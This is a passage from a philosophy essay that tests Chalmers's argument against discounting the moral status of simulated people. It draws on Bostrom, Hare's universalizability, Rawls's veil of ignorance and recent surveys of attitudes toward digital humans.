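If one civilisation in a hundred gets this far and each of those runs a thousand simulations, then *pn* is 10 and about 91% of people are simulated. Bostrom thinks that someone who can't tell from her experiences which group she is in should treat this fraction as her chance of being simulated.

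He concludes that at least one of three things is true: nearly all civilisations die out before they get this far, nearly none of the survivors choose to run many ancestor-simulations, or we are almost certainly simulated. He thought it reasonable to divide one's confidence roughly evenly among the three. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Chalmers gives at least a 50% chance that conscious, human-like simulations are possible, and at least a 50% chance that, if they are possible, civilisations will create many of them. He multiplies the two to get at least a 25% chance that we are simulated.

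Bostrom adds that if we ever ran ancestor-simulations, we would have strong evidence against the first two possibilities and would have to conclude that we were simulated too. We would also have to suspect that our simulators were simulated. So a defender of the location exception should be least confident that she lives in the top-level universe when she is running a simulation of people and wondering whether she may kill them.

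She would learn less from a smaller project. If a company simulated only Jean's settlement, that would show that conscious simulations are possible. But if every simulated person anywhere lived in a sealed settlement on a remote planet, anyone who could walk along a beach would know they weren't simulated.

### Judges in our own cause

The argument now depends mainly on premise 2. Chalmers says that, from our perspective, our simulators may not kill five of us to save one of them. But we would be the victims, so perhaps we accept premise 2 only because we don't want to die.

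The simulators have an interest in the answer too. The location exception gives the highest status to people in the top-level universe, and those who find it attractive usually assume that they live there. If self-interest discredits what we think about killing Tom, it also discredits what Orla thinks. Ignoring both sides would leave us with no answer, which would not support the exception.

We can also remove self-interest from the argument. Suppose you discover that your body lies in a pod in Orla's universe, while everyone else you have ever met is a pure sim. The location exception now favours you, but most of us wouldn't conclude that killing your sister had always been less serious than killing you. Affection for your sister may influence that answer, so we can replace her with a stranger on a train. It is still hard to believe that a murderer who had to choose between you and the stranger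 should have chosen her because your body was in a pod.

Taking the victim's side also reminds us what is at stake. Chalmers admits that his view can seem unreasonable from a certain perspective, because it would let a human being die to save "a few computer processes". That may describe Tom accurately, but it leaves out his daughter, his bad knee and his plans for the summer. When we imagine being Tom, we remember these things, which Orla might forget when she looks at a screen of figures. This may be the most useful thing about the reversal. It doesn't settle the matter, because Orla could agree that Tom has as much to lose as she does and still insist that his loss counts for less.

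### Whether the premise assumes the conclusion

She could also object that premise 2 is just the denial of her view. If living below the top-level universe lowers people's moral status, then killing us is less wrong if we are simulated, and she was already prepared to accept that.

Every counterexample is open to this complaint. Someone who thinks lying is always wrong can make it against the example of a murderer at the door who asks where his intended victim is hiding. The example still persuades people who are more confident that they may lie to the murderer than that lying is always wrong. Premise 2 would beg the question only if people had no reason to believe it other than having already rejected the exception.

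Chalmers's view of virtual worlds provides an independent reason. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he says that if we are in a simulation, the trees, cats and chairs in it are still real. They are made of digital processes, but they affect us and exist whatever we think about them. On this view, finding out that we are simulated would be a bit like finding out that a solid table is mostly empty space, which is surprising but doesn't stop us from putting cups on it. Similarly, Tom would still drive a real bus, and anyone who pushed him in front of it would really kill him.

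People can accept all this without having any opinion about moral status, so none of it depends on the exception being false. It doesn't prove premise 2 either, because a defender of the exception can agree that Tom really dies and still think his death matters less than Orla's. But it removes one tempting reason for thinking so, which is that nothing in a simulation really happens.

### People who accept the result

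Not everyone shares the reaction Chalmers hopes for. In an online discussion about what we would owe simulated people, one commenter applied the same standard to himself, writing that he would value his own existence less, or not at all, if he found himself in certain kinds of simulation.

But a person can place little value on his own life without having a lower moral status. If a patient in despair no longer cares whether he lives, his nurses still have just as strong a duty not to murder him. The commenter can perhaps give up some of his own claims, but not Tom's. He also says "certain kinds" of simulation, so he may have something other than level in mind. Another commenter mentions a simulation run by somebody hostile, whose inhabitants might prefer the end of their world to endless torture, but they would be judging how good their lives were.

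In a case from the same discussion, one of us must decide whether to sacrifice our whole world for the simulators. A very powerful being has threatened the universe that runs ours. According to a golden tablet, he can destroy our world, and the simulators will then lose only an old program. If he refuses, the being will roll a die and, on a three or higher, destroy the simulators' Earth and all its simulations, including ours.

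Suppose that the two worlds have equal populations. Let the loss of the simulators' world count as 1 and the loss of ours as *w*. Destroying our world costs *w* for certain, while refusing has a two in three chance of costing 1 + *w*. If we simply try to lose as little as possible on average, he should destroy our world whenever

*w* < ⅔ × (1 + *w*),

which means whenever *w* is less than 2. So he should do it even if one of us counts for one and a half times as much as a simulator. Someone who would destroy our world in this case hasn't shown that he thinks we matter less. One participant reaches a similar conclusion about a version of the case, but admits that he might not go through with it, just as he might not kill himself to save ten other people. What we would be willing to do for our simulators is therefore an unreliable guide to what we think we are worth compared with them.

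### A discount that applies only between levels

A defender can reply more subtly that premise 2 may seem true because we are thinking of ordinary murders. If Tom's neighbour kills him for his watch, we feel sure that this is as wrong as we always thought, whatever level our universe is on. The defender can agree, and say that level matters only when people on different levels have conflicting interests. On this view, Tom and his neighbour count equally, but when Tom's interests conflict with Orla's, hers count for more.

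This may explain some of our confidence in premise 2. To test the narrower view, we have to imagine somebody in Orla's universe killing Tom. Suppose an engineer there deletes him to save electricity worth exactly as much to the engineer as the watch was to the neighbour. Tom loses the same life in both cases, and both killers have the same petty motive. On the narrower view, the engineer's act is less wrong than the neighbour's.

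Tom is the same man in both cases, so the difference must come from how the killer is related to him. The defender is therefore making a claim about what people on one level may do to people on another. She is no longer saying that Tom has a lower moral status, since everybody would have to take that into account, including his neighbour. She might base her claim on partiality towards her own world, but partiality seems at most to let us rescue our own people first. She might instead say that the engineer helped to create Tom, but parents can't excuse killing a child in this way. If she has another basis, she needs to state it.

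Another participant in the online discussion openly favours whichever universe he is in, and expects the people in every other universe to favour theirs. His view stays consistent when the roles are reversed, because he would let our simulators put themselves ahead of us. But it gives the top level no special importance. If Orla may kill Tom to save one of her own people, then Tom may also kill Orla to save one of his, and Orla has the advantage only because the computer is in her building.

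### Supposing that we are chickens

A critic might object that the reversal proves too much, because it would also seem to show that chickens have the same moral status as people. If we imagine that we are chickens and again answer from our own perspective, we will presumably say that it is unacceptable for humans to kill us.

Chalmers doesn't accept that conclusion. In *Reality+* he says that most people think humans matter more than birds, and his intuition wavers when he imagines choosing between killing one conscious chicken and killing a planet of unconscious zombies. Since he allows that status may depend on how conscious a being is, he needs a reason why the reversal works for simulated people but not for chickens.

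Supposing that we are simulated changes the level of our universe but leaves our minds exactly as they are, while supposing that we are ordinary chickens removes our language, our plans and most of our memories. On almost any theory of moral status, at least some of these matter, so it isn't surprising if our status changes when we lose them.

We could instead imagine being chickens with human minds. If a witch turned a man into a chicken that still remembered his children and understood what the axe was for, killing him would be as wrong as killing any other man. The reversal correctly shows that having a chicken's body doesn't lower anyone's moral status. We can't learn anything similar about zombies this way, because a zombie has no point of view to imagine.

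### The Golden Rule and universalizability

The reversal resembles the Golden Rule, the principle that we should treat others as we would want them to treat us. Kant complained that a criminal could use this rule to argue against the judge who sentences him, since the judge wouldn't want to go to prison either. Chalmers avoids the problem by asking whether killing us would be *acceptable*, whatever we might want. A judge who wouldn't want to go to prison can still think that she ought to go if she had committed the crime. But answering Chalmers's question already requires a moral judgement, so the reversal can't persuade someone who has no moral objection to killing us.

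R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, argued from consistency. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963) he imagines that A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. If B says he ought to imprison A, he has to accept that C ought to imprison him, unless he can point to some general difference between the cases. Hare called this feature of moral judgements universalizability. Simulations could form a similar chain, with Jean in our computer and us in Orla's. If we say we may delete Jean because we simulate her, we have to accept that Orla may delete us.

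The location exception, however, passes this test. "People in the top-level universe" is a general description, so a defender of the exception can apply it to everyone, including herself. She can also say how our case differs from Orla's, since Orla lives in the top-level universe and, if Orla is simulating us, we don't. Consistency alone therefore doesn't refute her, unless she claims the higher status for herself wherever she turns out to live.

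Hare then asked whether people could still accept their principles after vividly imagining being the people affected by them. He describes a Nazi who sees apparently conclusive evidence that he and his wife are of Jewish descent. The man could consistently ask the authorities to send them both to a death camp, but Hare thought hardly anyone would. He called anyone who would a fanatic, and admitted that his method couldn't refute such a person. The commenter who would value himself less in a simulation is at most a very mild case, since he speaks only about his own existence. Hare had to invent the evidence in his story, but if Chalmers's estimate of 25% is anywhere near right, a defender of the location exception already faces a serious chance of belonging to the group she ranks lower.

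### Choosing without knowing one's level

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they didn't know their own class, talents or place in it. We can extend the veil so that they also don't know whether they live in the top-level universe or in a simulation.

Suppose an accident threatens two people at the top level and three simulated people, and we can save only one group. If each simulated person counts for half, we should save the two, because 2 is more than 1.5. If one of these five people doesn't know which of them she is, her chance of dying is 3/5 under the discount and 2/5 if everyone counts equally. If she wants to live, she will reject the discount. When the choice is between one top-level person and one simulated person, as with Tom and Orla, her chance of dying is 1/2 under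 either rule, so self-interest gives her no reason to prefer one.

Used this way, the veil also implies that a surgeon may kill one healthy patient to save four others, which many people would resist. Someone who might be any of the five improves her chances by letting the surgeon do it. So the veil helps show that we should count people equally, but not that we may never kill one person to save more. Rawls meant it for choosing a society's basic institutions, not for single emergencies.

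We also have to decide who goes behind the veil. Including Jean assumes that her interests count equally, which a defender of the location exception will dispute. Rawls thought that we owe equal justice to anyone who can have a sense of justice and a conception of a good life, and simulated humans can have both. But he was thinking of people who cooperate in one society, and Tom and Orla have never met. The reversal is simpler than Rawls's method because it requires only our judgement about one killing, not an imaginary meeting. But it also leaves less to argue about with a fanatic who simply disagrees.

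### Supposing that our simulation is brief

Chalmers says that supposing we are simulated will show the drawbacks of both exceptions, but his closing question is only about location. To test the brevity exception, we also have to suppose that our simulation is short, either in the simulators' time or in ours.

It could be astonishingly short for the simulators. Bostrom estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take at most about 10^35 operations. He thinks that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform about 10^42 operations a second, so the whole run would take

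10^35 / 10^42 = 10^−7 seconds,

or a ten-millionth of a second. If our universe runs at this speed, every war, marriage and toothache in history has fitted into far less time than a blink. Few of us would conclude that none of them had mattered much. The reversal therefore works very well against the idea that people matter less when their simulation is short by an outside clock.

Now suppose our simulation will be short for us, because it ends at midnight tonight. Bostrom notes that if we were about to run ancestor-simulations of our own, the people at the top might stop ours to avoid supplying the extra computing power. If you burn your hand on the oven at noon, it seems to matter as much as it would if the world were going to last, and the same is true of everyone else who gets hurt today. If that is right, a short future doesn't lower our moral status.

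The reversal is much less useful for judging how much you would lose by dying early. Suppose nobody can prevent the shutdown, and someone kills you an hour before it. You lose one hour, even from your own point of view. If a doctor in the simulators' universe could save either you or a woman with forty years ahead of her, you might well agree that the doctor should save the woman, without thinking that her status was higher than yours.

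So the brevity version of premise 2 is ambiguous. "If our simulation is about to end, killing us is not less wrong" seems true if it means that we still deserve the same respect. It is more doubtful if it means that each of us loses as much as someone with decades to live, which the deprivation account denies. The reversal does help when the simulators choose when to shut down the simulation. If they told us that we had nothing to complain about because we had only an hour left, we could object that they were the ones choosing to turn the computer off.

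Finally, suppose that our simulation began five minutes ago. This is much harder to imagine accurately, because we go on thinking about our childhoods and old friends, none of which would be real. We may be judging people with long pasts when we mean to judge people with none. This probably doesn't affect our judgement about a burn, because a burn hurts whatever happened before it. It could easily affect our judgement about what someone loses by dying, since we may imagine death cutting off friendships that never existed.

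### Simulators who fear their own simulators

In his paper, Bostrom also suggests a reason for simulators to behave well that doesn't depend on anyone's moral status. Like Schwitzgebel and Garza, he compares simulators to gods, but he adds that simulators who are themselves simulated have their own gods, who can impose sanctions on them. He suggests this possibility might constrain how people throughout the hierarchy behave. In the 2001 version, he exempted those at the top. In the version he published in 2003, he added that even they might have a reason to behave ethically, because they couldn't be sure they were at the top.

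We can work out roughly how strong this reason is. Suppose that Orla would gain *g* by deleting Tom. Let *s* be the chance that she is simulated herself, *c* the chance that in that case her simulators would punish her for deleting him, and *k* the cost of the punishment to her. If nothing else is at stake, it is in her interest to spare him whenever

*s* × *c* × *k* > *g*.

If *s* is one in four and *c* is one in a thousand, the punishment has to be more than 4,000 times as bad for her as the deletion is good. The threat of such a punishment might be enough to protect Tom from someone who only wants to save a little electricity. But Orla knows almost nothing about what her simulators want. She also has to consider that they might reward her for deleting Tom, since running him uses their computer as well as hers.

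Unlike the moral argument, this reason depends on whether Orla is simulated. She would lose it if she became certain that she was at the top, or that nobody above her was watching. If her simulators were fond of zombies, she would have a self-interested reason to look after zombies as carefully as people, and if they enjoyed watching pain, she would have one to torture Tom. Chalmers asks her to imagine being simulated so that she will see what she is doing to Tom. Bostrom's suggestion gives her a reason to worry about what someone may do to her if she kills Tom, but it doesn't show that killing Tom wrongs him.

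### What people think of digital humans

Surveys give some idea of how much concern people in our own society would have for simulated humans. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reports the first wave of a regular survey of Americans by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation that studies attitudes to nonhuman minds. In late 2021, a nationally representative sample of 1,232 people answered questions about how much moral concern they had for various kinds of AI. Exact digital copies of human brains scored 3.33 on average, compared with 2.46 for AI characters in video games. People also tended to show more concern for kinds of AI that they saw as more closely connected with humans.

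In the main 2023 wave of their survey, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) found that the 1,169 respondents showed more concern for digital copies of human brains than for any other kind of AI listed. The average was 3.43 on a scale from 1 to 5. Respondents got no detailed explanation of each kind of AI, so some may have pictured a conscious person and others a file on a disk. We therefore can't infer from the score that people would give a conscious copy less than full concern.

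A smaller online study addressed this problem more directly by asking 400 Americans to imagine digital humans whose capacity for suffering and pleasure was exactly the same as ours. Participants rated how bad it would be to harm one, on a scale where 100 meant as bad as harming an ordinary human. The average rating was 44.4 for digital humans and 83.9 for chimpanzees.

Most of this large apparent discount for being simulated seems to come from participants who didn't believe the description of digital humans. Participants had just read that digital humans would be as capable of suffering as we are, but on average they rated that capacity at only 53.7 out of 100. After a short conversation in which an AI model argued that digital humans matter equally, the average rating for capacity to suffer rose to 63.7 and the rating for harm to 56.9. The researchers warn that some participants may only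 have been giving the answers they thought were expected.

The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. This may have lowered the scores. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) compared 1,510 people from Prolific with 1,099 from a more representative sample. On an index of moral concern for AIs, the Prolific group averaged 2.51 and the other group 2.94. Differences in age, politics and the other characteristics they examined explained only about 4% of this gap, so researchers can't easily correct for it.

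Participants in the online study may have discounted harm to digital humans for reasons unrelated to consciousness. For digital humans, the average rating for harm was about nine points lower than the rating for capacity to suffer, compared with about three points lower for chimpanzees. But the description didn't mention which universe the digital humans lived in or how long they would live, so the participants may have been thinking of something else, such as what digital humans are made of. The researchers also didn't ask participants to imagine being digital humans. It would be easy to ask half of them to do this first and see whether they gave higher ratings than the rest.
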